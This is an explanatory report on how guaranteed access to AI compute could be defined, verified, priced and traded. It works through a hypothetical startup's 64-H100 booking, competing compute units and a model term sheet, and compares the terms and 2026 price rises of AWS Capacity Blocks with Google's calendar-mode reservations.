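# Guaranteed access to AI compute: how reservations and certificates are verified, enforced, priced and traded

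## What a guarantee of compute access is

A guarantee of compute access is a promise that a stated amount of AI computing capacity, the processing power used to train and run AI models, will be usable at a stated time. Many developers rent machines by the hour from large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, or from neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. Ordinary rental does not guarantee future access, because customers get machines only if some are free when they ask. Since chips are scarce, buyers want a firmer promise, with terms that include what they receive if the machines are not available.

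### Compute and the GPU-hour

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but compute is physical. It consists mainly of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images that later proved well suited to training neural networks. Nvidia's widely used H100 predates its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

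The usual unit of account is the GPU-hour, the use of one such chip for one hour. An hour on a B200 yields more work than an hour on an H100, so a contract has to specify the chip or a way to convert between chips. For conversion, the exchange operator CME Group and the price-data firm Silicon Data have adopted a Standardized Compute Unit, which *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) defines as one H100 running for one hour at a set numerical precision, with fixed coefficients for other chips. The number of GPU-hours also doesn't show how many chips are available at once. Sixty-four chips for a day and one chip for 64 days make the same number of GPU-hours, but only the first arrangement can train a model that needs 64 chips at once.

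A hypothetical purchase will serve as an example throughout. A startup wants 64 H100 chips for 30 days, which is 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the bill is $138,240. That price is fairly close to real ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, recorded one-year H100 contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and a one-month buyer would not get the discounts that providers give for long commitments.

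An unused GPU-hour cannot be saved for later. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power American data centres, calculates the loss by multiplying the idle hours by the number of chips and by the spot price, which is the price of capacity for immediate use. The study puts that price at $2.40 per GPU-hour. If the startup's 64 chips stood idle for one day, 1,536 GPU-hours worth about $3,686 would be lost. This figure is a minimum, because an owner with no better use for the chips could have rented them out at the spot price. It assumes that renters can be found at that price, which is a safe assumption in a shortage but not in a glut.

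Electricity behaves in much the same way. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), noted the parallel in its August 2026 *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. It asked the public whether compute is storable and, in a footnote, quoted its own earlier description of electric energy as something that buyers must consume as they need it.

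Compute cannot be stored, which makes it harder to guarantee than a commodity such as wheat. A merchant who promises wheat for March can buy it in December and keep it in a silo, where an inspector can check it. A seller of March compute has only a machine that should be available then, if it still works, has power and isn't being used by another customer. The machine also loses value in the meantime as new generations of chips come out. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint on how to price such promises, therefore treats compute as a non-storable good that loses value on the manufacturers' release schedule and comes from sellers who may fail before delivery.

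Buyers' willingness to wait can partly substitute for storage. Vanessa Sochat and Daniel Milroy, computer scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, point out that researchers can often accept a later slot if they know when it will come. But they argue in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) that this requires firmer commitments about timing than cloud companies now give.

### Machines or money

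People use "reserved" and "guaranteed" for several kinds of claim. These differ in whether the holder receives machines or money, who has to provide them, and whether the holder can sell the claim.

| Claim | What the holder gets | Who owes it | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Machines now, if any are free | Nobody, until the rental starts | No |
| Spot rental | Spare machines, until the provider takes them back | The provider, for as long as it chooses | No |
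| Reservation | Machines in a stated period | One provider | Depends on the provider's terms |
| Access certificate | Machines in a stated period | An issuer, subject to outside checks | Yes |
| Option | A right to machines, or to a payment tied to their price | The option's seller | Depends on the contract |
| Future | Usually money | The exchange's clearing house | Yes, before it expires |
| Public allocation | Machine time, or credits for it | A government programme | Normally no |

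On-demand rental works until supply runs short. Providers then make customers apply for a quota, but Sochat and Milroy note that even an approved quota does not guarantee that machines are available. They cite a test in which the cloud could not supply the minimum number of machines for a cluster, and the wait still cost $4,000. By early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who held some would not give it back.

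Spot rental is cheaper but comes with a weaker guarantee. AWS offers spare machines at up to 90% below the on-demand price but can reclaim them with two minutes' notice, according to its *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*. A seller of firm capacity, by contrast, may not withdraw it when someone else offers more. From 2015 to 2021 AWS also sold an intermediate product, "spot blocks", which gave customers machines at spot prices for a fixed period. Sochat and Milroy guess that AWS dropped spot blocks because they were too similar to on-demand rental at a lower price.

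A reservation is a contract with one provider for stated capacity in a stated period. It is easily confused with a "reserved instance", a commitment to pay for one or three years in return for a lower rate, which Sochat and Milroy liken to a volume discount. AWS customers cannot cancel reserved instances, but *Simulating Dynamic Cloud Marketspaces* (2025) notes that they can resell unused ones on an AWS marketplace. The startup needs a capacity reservation, under which the provider sets machines aside and charges for them whether or not the customer uses them.

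In this report, an access certificate is a standard, transferable claim on stated capacity in a stated period, backed by checks on the issuer. Nobody appears to sell one, though some of its parts exist. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* describes reservations that already trade on an exchange and cloud reservations that customers can partly transfer. It defines a contract by its issuer, hardware grade, delivery period, settlement and value. The missing part is an independent check that the issuer will have the machines.

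A claim is worth more to the buyer if it is transferable. If the startup cancels its training run a week before the start and cannot resell its claim, it may lose the whole $138,240. Kelly Littlepage, whose company OneChronos is building a compute exchange and so has an interest in resale, said in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) that being unable to resell an asset can badly hurt its value.

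An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price up to a set date. Cloud companies do not commonly sell options on GPUs, but Sochat and Milroy propose something close, in which the provider holds a future slot for a customer, who has a short time to accept it before it returns to the on-demand market. A commercial seller would presumably charge for holding the slot.

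Futures are contracts traded on an exchange, and the ones that exchanges have designed for compute concern its price. CME Group (2026) announced two, which would track the monthly rent of an H100 chip and a B200 chip respectively. Other exchanges, too, were still seeking approval for theirs in mid-November, as Srinivasan reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026). A compute future can end in physical delivery, where the seller hands over usable capacity, or in cash settlement, a payment based on a price index. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to begin with cash settlement, because delivering compute is hard.

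A cash-settled contract fixes what the buyer spends but does not supply any machines. *TokenBank* (2026), which proposes such contracts for the price of AI services, sets the payment at the difference between the agreed price and a reference price observed later, multiplied by the amount covered. Suppose the startup agrees a forward price (a price fixed now for capacity to be used later) of $3 per GPU-hour on 46,080 GPU-hours. If the market price rises to $4, the startup receives $46,080 and pays $184,320 for machines, so it spends the planned $138,240. If the price falls to $2, it owes $46,080 and pays $92,160 for machines, which comes to the same total. The startup still has to find 64 chips, and in the conditions of early 2026 it might well have failed. That would not have breached the contract, which covered only the price.

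In public allocation, a government programme awards machine time outside the market, often free of charge, to applicants it judges deserving. The recipients use it for their own work.

### Who wants a guarantee

Half a cluster is of little use to a developer planning a training run. Sochat and Milroy describe large scientific simulations in which losing one machine can make the whole job fail. Similarly, when one chip drops out of a training run across 64 chips, the others generally have to stop and resume from the last saved state. Developers also have to worry about prices. In May 2026, Semafor reported, citing figures from the price-data startup Ornn, that H100 rents had risen 63% in a month.

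Data centre owners have the opposite fear, that rents will fall or tenants will leave, so they want guaranteed customers, and their lenders want them even more. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a newsletter commentary, describes neoclouds that build a large cluster only after a big AI lab has committed for at least three years, then borrow heavily against that commitment. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, told Semafor that financing is difficult because "no one knows how to measure risk in this space". She has a commercial interest in this view because she sells price data that would help measure the risk, but the three-year contracts suggest that lenders agree with her.

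Those contracts leave little capacity for anyone else, and according to Interconnect there is almost never any left for university labs by the time a cluster opens. Researchers also buy in an awkward pattern, since they may need a specialised cluster only a few times a month and pay from grants that they can spend only once. AWS sells short advance bookings of GPUs, called Capacity Blocks, but Sochat and Milroy put the cost of 32 H100 machines, each holding several chips, at about $26,000 for one day.

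### Why governments take an interest

Compute is one of the few inputs to AI that a government can steer. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: large computing sites are detectable, owners can exclude people from physical chips, compute is easy to quantify, and a few firms dominate key steps of the supply chain. A state that wants more AI research in universities, or more rivals to the largest companies, can therefore try to change who gets the chips. Federico Bandi, an economist cited by the CFTC, estimates that the compute installed at the end of 2025 yields services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

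The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends improving the financial market for compute so that startups and academics can use compute at scale. According to the plan, they struggle to do so because hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, often require long contracts that are "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". The plan's model is the existing spot and forward markets for commodities.

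The case for the idea is reasonable. According to Salmon, an AI company's chief operating officer calls a provider for a price, and small buyers cannot tell whether it is a good one. A public price would help them. If owners could also sell next spring's capacity in small pieces to many buyers, and lenders accepted those sales as security for loans, owners would depend less on a single tenant with a three-year contract.

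The doubts about a public compute market are at least as strong. The biggest providers may stay away because, as the trader Don Wilson has argued in remarks quoted by Semafor, they benefit from opaque pricing. Salmon, who favours a public market, grants that it could speed up demand more than supply and so raise margins. A contract that pays out in money does nothing for a university lab that has no budget to protect. Public allocation gives such a lab computing time directly, and the American government has done more to provide this than to create a market. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that shares out computing time, had supported more than 600 research teams, while no federal spot or forward market existed by late August 2026.

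### What any scheme has to settle

If the startup buys a certificate for its 64 H100s, someone has to decide exactly what the issuer has promised. The chips' nominal capacity is what their datasheets give. Their deliverable capacity, which is what the startup can use after losses from networking, heat, faults and other users, will be lower.

An issuer could certify itself, or a verifier could decide how much capacity the issuer may promise, which is called accreditation. Either one has to estimate capacity for a future month.

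What the issuer owes if it fails to deliver depends on how the loss is measured. If only 60 of the 64 promised chips work, the shortfall over the month is 2,880 GPU-hours. Those hours are worth $8,640 at the purchase price of $3, but replacing them would cost $11,520 if the market price has risen to $4. Neither sum would compensate a startup whose model would not train on 60 chips.

The price of the guarantee depends on those answers, since an issuer will charge more if it faces heavier penalties or keeps spare chips to avoid them. The terms must also specify who may hold the certificate. If anyone can hold one, the startup can sell when its plans change, but a hyperscaler can buy up every certificate on offer. Limiting ownership to startups and academics keeps the certificates with the people the Action Plan was meant to help, but a holder who needs to sell will have far fewer buyers.

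## What a certificate would have to specify

A certificate would have to specify where the chips are and how they are connected, as well as the number of chip-hours and the price. Suppose two issuers both offer the startup a certificate for 46,080 H100-hours at $3 an hour. One would supply 64 chips in a single data centre, with fast links for training. The other would supply 64 chips spread across eight countries, which could run 64 small jobs but not one large one.

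### Why a GPU-hour is not yet a commodity

Buyers treat a good as a commodity when it is fungible, meaning that any unit can replace any other. In its August request for comment, the CFTC took the preliminary view that compute may not be fungible yet. Its price depends on factors such as provider, region and type of contract. The agency therefore expects a futures market would have to standardise both the price index and the compute that sellers physically deliver. It asked which adjustments for quality or grade would make compute hours from different providers interchangeable. The request had drawn more than 100 responses by 29 October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

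The chip model is the most visible difference. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic-language article from October 2026, gives rents of about $5.86 an hour for a B200 and $2.77 for an H100. The name "H100" also covers several products. Nvidia sells the chip as a plug-in card or in a form called SXM5, which sits with seven others on one board with fast links between them. Lockwood (2026), in *Custom H100 GPUs*, records that Nvidia also sold a custom H100 to at least one customer, Meta. It has a lower power limit and about 95 GB of an older type of memory, while the standard SXM5 version has 80 GB of a newer type. Depending on the job, the custom chip could be better or worse than the one the startup expected.

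Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, so the links between them can matter as much as the chips. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026) points out that two clusters of identical chips differ in output because their networking, layout and configuration differ. Providers also differ in cooling, charges for moving data out and service terms, according to formvfunction's *Could Compute Become a Commodity?*. Together, these differences can be worth more than the gap between two generations of chip. CCIR's *Three Tiers of Intelligence Factory* (2026) sorts providers into three grades, and in April it put an H100-hour at $6.52, $3.59 and $2.69. At those rates, the startup's month would cost about $300,000 from the top grade and $124,000 from the bottom one. CCIR is a little-known site and adjusts its rates for productivity, so the exact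 spread is doubtful.

Location affects the price of power, the delay in reaching users and the laws that apply to the data. Security matters because customers often share a network. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements*, the standard that this GPU marketplace sets for its suppliers, requires that no customer be able to reach another's GPU memory or traffic. SF Compute also warns suppliers that a server may pass every performance test and still be unusable because of its software settings. The start time matters because nobody can store compute.

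According to Al Bayan, the firms that tried to trade internet bandwidth in 1999 also struggled to agree on a standard, because reliability and service varied so much. Their attempts ended when Enron, the main backer, collapsed, so the lack of a standard was not the only cause of failure.

### Naming a chip model

Most of the market defines its unit by naming a chip. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate hourly price indexes for the H100, A100 and B200. Compute Desk (2026) announced on 3 December that futures based on its prices had begun trading on an EU-regulated exchange, with one index each for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. The law firm Cahill explains in *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026) that separate indexes are preferred because how much faster one chip is than another depends on numerical precision, workload, memory, links and software.

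A contract for physical delivery needs more detail than a price index, which can identify a chip by name alone because it only has to follow the market. Cahill's example is a contract for "Grade A H200, U.S. East", which would have to name the exact product, region, type of interconnect, performance standard, service level and method of verification. The firm would also define delivery as exclusive and verifiable access for the whole contract period, so a promise of "best efforts" would not count.

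SF Compute's requirements are an example of such a grade. For an H100 cluster, the company accepts only the 80 GB SXM5 version, eight to a server, with a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each chip. It also sets minimum standards for system memory, storage, power supply and repair times. Contracts cite a fixed version of the requirements, so later edits cannot change what a supplier owes.

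The marketplace Computable already sells something close to an access certificate. Users can buy, sell and redeem H100 hours for particular calendar weeks, with prices starting at $2.62 per GPU-hour, according to a profile by Extruct AI. To be a full certificate, the product would also need an independent check on the sellers.

### Converting every chip into one unit

A unit of compute that means the same quantity on every chip would let buyers compare the chips in a mixed fleet by a single number, and a contract in that unit could outlast any one chip. *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order*, a newsletter essay by Friedman, draws an analogy with natural gas, which trades in units of heat that are trustworthy because the meters trace back to standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Friedman wants NIST to do the same for compute by scoring each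 chip on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect and energy efficiency, relative to a fixed reference, and combining the scores with published weights.

Cloud companies have tried standard performance ratings for ordinary processors, with discouraging results. AWS once rated its machines against a 2006–07 server processor, then moved towards counting processor cores. Microsoft had a similar rating, the Azure Compute Unit, but has stopped publishing it. Microsoft's *Azure compute unit (ACU)* explains that the rating was of limited use for predicting performance and advises users to run their own workload on the machine instead.

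AI chips now have several rival units, many with the same name. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* found at least five meanings of "SCU", for standard or standardized compute unit, as well as related units under other names. They include these:

| Unit | What one unit is | What one H100 supplies in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| SCU, CME Group and Silicon Data | An H100 running for an hour at 16-bit precision, with fixed coefficients for other chips | 1 |
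| SCU, Kohlenberg | The datasheet rating of one H100 | A rating of 1, held for an hour |
| SCU, Symmetric Research | A measure of cluster capacity for valuing loan collateral | Depends on the cluster and its work |
| SCU, Tianyi Cloud | The computing speed of a reference chip multiplied by its bandwidth | Depends on the reference chip and the task |
| D-PIN SCU | The rating of one H100, corrected for running conditions | At most 1 |
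| DCU, DataCanvas | 312 trillion operations per second for an hour | About 3.2 |
| NCU, COIL | 20 kilowatt-hours of certified computing | 0.035 at full power |

CME and Kohlenberg use "SCU" for different units, which could cause expensive mistakes. CME's SCU includes an hour of use, so the startup needs 46,080 of them for the month. Kohlenberg's is a rating of hardware, so the startup needs 64. An order for "64 SCU" could mean the whole month's cluster or one hour of it.

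The weights are also a matter of choice. Kohlenberg's unit, proposed in 2026 as part of a compute clearinghouse, gives 50% of the weight to the chip's arithmetic speed, 20% each to memory size and memory bandwidth, and 10% to the server's CPU. The D-PIN unit leaves out the CPU and gives 35% to arithmetic speed, 20% to memory size, 25% to memory bandwidth, 15% to the links between chips and 5% to energy efficiency. Each set of weights suits some jobs better than others, and a buyer whose job needs only arithmetic pays for memory under both.

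### Measuring what the buyer can use

A datasheet gives a chip's nominal capacity, but the startup needs deliverable capacity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, from October 2026, is the most detailed attempt to define a unit that accounts for the difference. Four researchers at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai wrote it about their own company's system, D-PIN, a network that pools AI servers in ordinary buildings. They divide the difference into three gaps. The topology gap is the loss from communication between chips, and the runtime gap is the loss from heat, faults and other users. The behavioural gap is the difference between what a seller claims and what its machines can do. No formula can remove that gap, so D-PIN tests its sellers with timed computations and sets penalties meant to make overclaiming unprofitable.

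The formula starts from the weighted datasheet score, on which an H100 rates exactly 1, and multiplies it by corrections:

deliverable capacity = nominal capacity × network factor × heat factor × fault factor × (1 − share in use by others)

The network factor depends on both the job and the hardware, because it compares the job's communication needs with the speed of the links. In the worked example, eight H100s on one board can each send and receive about 514 gigabytes per second in a common communication pattern, and each can do 989 trillion operations per second. That is about 1,923 operations for each byte sent. A job that does more computing per byte than this can keep the chips busy, but one that does half as much runs at half speed at best, because the chips wait for data.

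A new seller receives a preset factor based on its type of network until measurements replace it. The preset ranges from 0.95 for eight fully linked chips down to 0.50 for chips with only a loose connection over the public network. In the team's test of a server with eight H100s, exchanges of 2 gigabytes reached 93% of the theoretical speed, while those of 1 megabyte reached only 40%. The team puts the factor between 0.75 and 0.87 for the message sizes typical of training, well below the preset 0.95.

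The other corrections are simpler. The heat factor is the chip's actual clock speed divided by its rated speed, since chips slow down when they overheat. The fault factor is the share of memory still working or the share of computing units still working, whichever is lower. The last correction subtracts the capacity other users occupy.

The startup's 64 chips count as 60.8 units at the preset network factor. If they run at 97% of their rated speed and two of them have failed, the total falls to about 57.1 units, or 41,136 unit-hours over the month instead of 46,080. A certificate for exclusive use should have no loss from other users. The fault factor favors the issuer too much in this case, because losing two chips lowers the total by only 3% but can stop a training run altogether.

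D-PIN's trial gives little support for the corrections so far. In August 2026 the company ran ten servers at one site in Shanghai, where cooling was ample and no hardware degraded, so the heat and fault factors were both 1 and changed nothing. Six months of Alibaba's records on 155,410 GPUs, which the paper cites, are better evidence that owners cannot deliver everything they have. Some idle GPUs were unusable because they lacked ordinary processors or were in the wrong part of the network. Because of these problems and safety reserves, Alibaba could allocate only 68% of its GPUs until a new scheduling method raised the figure to 93%.

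The paper's two sets of ratings disagree, which is its most revealing evidence. D-PIN publishes one set, based on internal benchmarks, and the team computed the other from datasheets, using the weights above.

| Chip | From datasheets | Published by D-PIN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
| AMD MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
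| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |

The team takes these differences as proof that datasheets cannot measure deliverable compute. That argument holds up fairly well for the MI300X. AMD's datasheet figures beat the H100's on four of the five measures and fall less than half a percent short on the fifth, the links between chips. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest part, so no choice of weights could bring the MI300X below 0.99. If the measured 0.89 is right, something missing from the datasheet must explain the gap, and software is a likely cause.

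Nobody outside the company can check whether 0.89 is right, because D-PIN has not published its benchmark records. The weights are starting values based on industry experience, and the team has not yet run its method for improving them on a full set of measurements. Huawei publishes no chip-level figures for the Ascend 910B, so its datasheet score rests partly on an academic estimate made by taking a chip apart, but that estimate's margin of error is far too small to explain the gap between the datasheet score and the published rating. D-PIN bills in its own unit, so it has a commercial interest in the ratings. For the seven servers it has benchmarked, the published ratings add up to 39.6 units and the datasheet ratings to about 34.5. This does not show that the published ratings are inflated, but buyers should be able to check the unit a seller uses.

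### Scattered chips, old chips and substitutes

Two of the three definitions cannot distinguish the startup's two offers, 64 H100s in one cluster and 64 spread across eight countries. The bare chip name is the same for both, and a fixed conversion counts both as 64 units. D-PIN's preset factors give 60.8 units for the cluster and 32 for the scattered chips. The cluster should count for more, but 32 is the wrong figure for almost every buyer. It is too low for a buyer with 64 separate small jobs, who loses nothing from the distance, and may be too high for a buyer training one large model, who might not be able to use the chips at all.

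The preset figure of 0.50 also applies to any connection up to 50 gigabytes per second, which is the 400 gigabits per second that SF Compute requires for each chip inside a cluster. It therefore also covers SF Compute's minimum for a large cluster's internet connection, which works out at 125 megabits per second for each chip, or 3,200 times less. Writing the required network speed into the certificate distinguishes such connections better than any of the three units.

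Time is harder to specify because chip generations last only about two years. Friedman argues that any contract running more than about 18 months ahead contains a hidden bet on how an old chip will convert into a new one. There is no agreed ratio. Al Bayan's prices make a B200 worth 2.1 H100s, while CCIR's make it worth 1.3, 1.4 or 1.8, depending on the grade of provider. Cahill adds that H100-hours may have no rental market by 2030, and that contracts therefore need rules for when a generation retires and what replaces it.

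Chips do not always lose value steadily as they age. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that once the Blackwell generation shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". The rent for an H100, which is a Hopper chip, did fall from $8 an hour in early 2024 to under $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan, but it rose again in the shortage that SemiAnalysis described. A rule that marks a certificate down by a fixed amount each year would have been badly wrong in 2026.

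Definitions that convert between chips can survive a change of generation, but the conversion rates may change. D-PIN uses the H100 as its reference chip but could adopt another. If the new reference were exactly twice the old one on every measure, all ratings would halve and their ratios would stay the same. But real chips improve unevenly. A new reference with three times the arithmetic speed and twice the memory would change how existing chips compare with one another, and the company would have to recalculate the whole table. A certificate in those units could gain or lose value as a result, so it would have to name the version of the table that applies, just as SF Compute's contracts name the version of its requirements.

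The number of substitute chips an issuer must supply depends heavily on which rating is used. Suppose the issuer has no H100s on the delivery day and offers AMD's MI300X instead. Replacing the startup's 64 chips would take 42 MI300Xs on the datasheet ratings, but 72 on D-PIN's published ratings. A rating can also overstate how useful a chip is for a particular job. AMD designed the MI308X for the Chinese market with less than a quarter of the H100's arithmetic speed, yet its large memory gives it a datasheet rating of 1.12. An issuer could therefore claim that 58 of them more than replace 64 H100s, even though a training run that depends on arithmetic speed would take several times as long.

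Buyers can set a conversion ratio that reflects their own job by stating which alternatives they would accept. Salmon's Bloomberg article, *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025), describes auctions in which a bidder who prefers B200s can also offer a slightly lower price for more hours on H100s. Alternatively, a reader who replied to Friedman suggested contracts for a stated speed and reliability, which the provider could meet with any hardware. The reader thought this feasible for answering users' requests with a finished model, but conceded that many workloads depend on particular hardware. A startup training a new model probably has such a workload.

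Some substitutes need no conversion because they are at least as good on every measure. Nvidia's H200 uses the same computing die as the H100 and draws the same power, but its memory is faster and larger, at 141 GB instead of 80. The startup could accept H200s one for one without agreeing on any weights.

### A term sheet for the startup

By these tests, it is better for a certificate to name the chip and add measured minimums for the things its name leaves out. Each added condition narrows the market, because it rules out machines that the issuer might have used and buyers who might have taken the certificate later. The terms below therefore cover only properties that could make the cluster useless to the startup or change its price. The technical minimums follow SF Compute's published requirements where they exist.

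| Clause | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 Nvidia H100 SXM5 chips with 80 GB each, in eight servers | Cards and custom versions share the H100 name but perform differently |
| Quantity | All 64 chips at once, for 720 hours | A total of 46,080 GPU-hours would also allow 32 chips for 60 days |
| Network | One cluster, with 400 gigabits per second per chip between servers | Scattered chips cannot train the startup's model |
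| Performance | At least 95% of the stated network speed, and no slowing from heat under sustained load | Direct limits cover the main losses without a conversion unit |
| Memory and storage | 1 TB of ordinary memory per server and 256 TB of shared storage | Chips stand idle while they wait for data |
| Data charges | No fees for moving data in or out | Fees would raise the price after the sale |
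| Location | One named data centre | Power supply, delay and data law vary from place to place |
| Security | No other customer on the servers, and a separate partition of the network | Sharing takes capacity and exposes the startup's model and data |
| Software | A stated operating system, with driver and firmware versions on record | The startup should not spend paid hours making machines usable |
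| Start | A fixed date and hour, with acceptance tests complete beforehand | A 72-hour test inside the period would use up $13,824 of chip time |
| Verification | A tester independent of the issuer signs the results | The issuer gains from overstating its capacity |
| Substitutes | H200 SXM5 chips one for one, anything else only with the holder's consent | The H200 is at least as good on every measure, so nobody has to agree on weights |
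| Ageing | Issue no more than 12 months before the start date | A longer wait adds a bet on the next generation of chips |
| Version | The edition of the technical standard in force on the day of issue | Later revisions should not change what the holder owns |
| Transfer | The certificate passes to a new holder whole | Splitting it would leave two clusters too small for the original job |

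## How firm the reservations now on sale are

The startup cannot buy a certificate on those terms today, but it can reserve machines from a large cloud company for a few weeks or sign a multi-year contract with a neocloud. Either way, it normally has to pay whether or not it uses the machines. The seller's duties are harder to determine, because cloud companies spread them over user guides, price lists and service terms, and neoclouds publish only summaries of their largest contracts.

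### Booking an AWS Capacity Block

An AWS Capacity Block reserves a group of AI machines between two fixed dates. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can book up to 64 machines in one block, up to eight weeks ahead, and AWS places them close together on a fast network. The startup would need eight machines with eight H100s each.

To find a block, the customer enters the number of machines, the length of the booking and a range of dates. AWS then shows up to six available blocks with their start times, locations and prices, according to AWS's *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks*. AWS does not hold offers, so a block goes to whoever buys it first.

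The startup could not book its 30 days in one block. AWS sells blocks of one to 14 days, or of whole weeks up to 182 days, so the nearest lengths are 28 and 35 days. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a rate of $5.191 per H100-hour for most American regions from July 2026. At that rate, 28 days would cost about $223,000 and 35 days about $279,000. The startup expected to pay $138,240 for 30 days at $3 an hour. It could try to add a two-day block after a 28-day one, but AWS might have none free on those dates.

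The customer also loses the end of the booking, because AWS starts shutting down ordinary machines 30 minutes before a block ends. *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* explains that AWS needs the time to clean the machines for the next customer. Half an hour matters little in a month, but the handover shows that a block uses machines that are already running. Its main risks are therefore breakdowns and scheduling mistakes, not construction delays.

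AWS charges the full price in advance. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, it bills the customer between five minutes and 12 hours after the purchase and releases the block if the payment fails. The price then stays fixed, even if AWS raises its rates before the start date. This protects the customer from price rises for up to eight weeks, but AWS holds the payment for the same period.

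Once a customer has paid for a block, AWS does not allow them to cancel, move or split it. Since February 2026, a company has been able to share a block among its own AWS accounts, as AWS announced in *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026), so one team can use hours that another doesn't need. But the AWS Customer Agreement forbids customers to resell AWS services, including those hours, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' terms. AWS does let customers resell reserved instances, but this transfers a discount rather than the machines.

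AWS writes much less about failures on its own side. Its guide to Capacity Blocks describes a procedure for UltraServers, groups of machines joined by especially fast links. If AWS detects a fault in one, it notifies the customer and generally leaves the machines running. The customer can keep using the faulty hardware, or shut everything down, open a support case and wait for the repair. The guide includes no offer to refund the lost time or extend the block, and no similar procedure for ordinary machines like the startup's. Any compensation AWS owes depends on separate service-level agreements, which apply to certain services under its Customer Agreement. If a fault stopped the startup's training run for two days, about $16,000 of chip time it had already paid for would go unused.

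### Three price rises in 2026

A Capacity Block fixes the price of only one booking, and in 2026 the next booking usually cost more. The rates below are for a p5e.48xlarge, an AWS machine with eight H200 chips, in most regions. The last column gives the cost of eight machines for 28 days at each rate.

| Period | Price per machine-hour | Rise | Eight machines for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | $34.61 | | $186,000 |
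| From January | $39.80 | 15% | $214,000 |
| From July | $47.76 | 20% | $257,000 |
| From October | About $54.90 | About 15% | About $295,000 |

The October figures are based on the assumption that the announced average rise applied in full to this machine. If so, its price rose 59% in ten months.

AWS made the January change over a weekend without telling customers separately, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*. It was the first rise after three cuts, one in 2024 and two in 2025. A spokesperson told ITPro (*AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*) that the new price reflected the supply and demand AWS expected that quarter. The cloud economist Corey Quinn, quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%*, instead called it a policy decision, noting that AWS had raised its published base rates by the same proportion in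 every region. The global chip shortage could also explain a uniform rise, so this does not settle the argument. But it does show that "dynamic" pricing here means a rate that AWS sets for months at a time, by a method buyers cannot see.

The Miami Herald's *Amazon quietly raises price tag on EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* reported the July price rise on 27 June, and the new rates took effect on 1 July. Customers are charged the rate on the day they buy a block, so one who booked eight p5e machines on 30 June for 28 days would have paid about $43,000 less than one who made the same booking a day later, even if both bookings started in August.

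In October AWS raised prices by about 15% again, this time on everything from the old A100 to the B300. Kurschat (2026), in *Amazon-Aktie*, a German article for investors, took the rise on the A100 as the clearest sign of scarcity, because old chips would normally get cheaper if newer ones were available. He also suggested that Amazon was passing on the higher cost of memory chips. Both explanations could be true, since a seller can pass on its costs more easily when buyers have no alternative.

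Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from Ornn, found that market rents had risen 160% during the year for H200s and 35% for H100s. AWS's H200 prices therefore rose much less than market rents, although they may have started higher.

When AWS raised prices in January, it repeated its commitment not to raise its fixed prices, which include on-demand rental. One user quoted by InfoQ thought this commitment meant little, because customers can rarely start these machines on demand and have to buy Capacity Blocks instead. If that is right, customers usually have to pay a price that AWS can change.

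### Google's reservations and AWS's longer ones

Google's nearest equivalent is a future reservation in "calendar mode". According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, a customer can look up available GPU machines up to 60 days ahead, then request up to 80 of them for one to 90 days, starting at least 87 hours later. Within a minute, Google either approves the request or returns an error because the chosen zone lacks the machines. A review that quick can hardly be more than an availability check. The startup could reserve exactly 30 days.

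After approving a request, Google creates an empty reservation and adds the machines at the start time, when it also begins to charge. If the machines fail to arrive, a Google customer is less exposed than an AWS customer because it has paid nothing yet. Google lists six states for a request, from pending approval to fulfilled or cancelled, and none covers a failed delivery.

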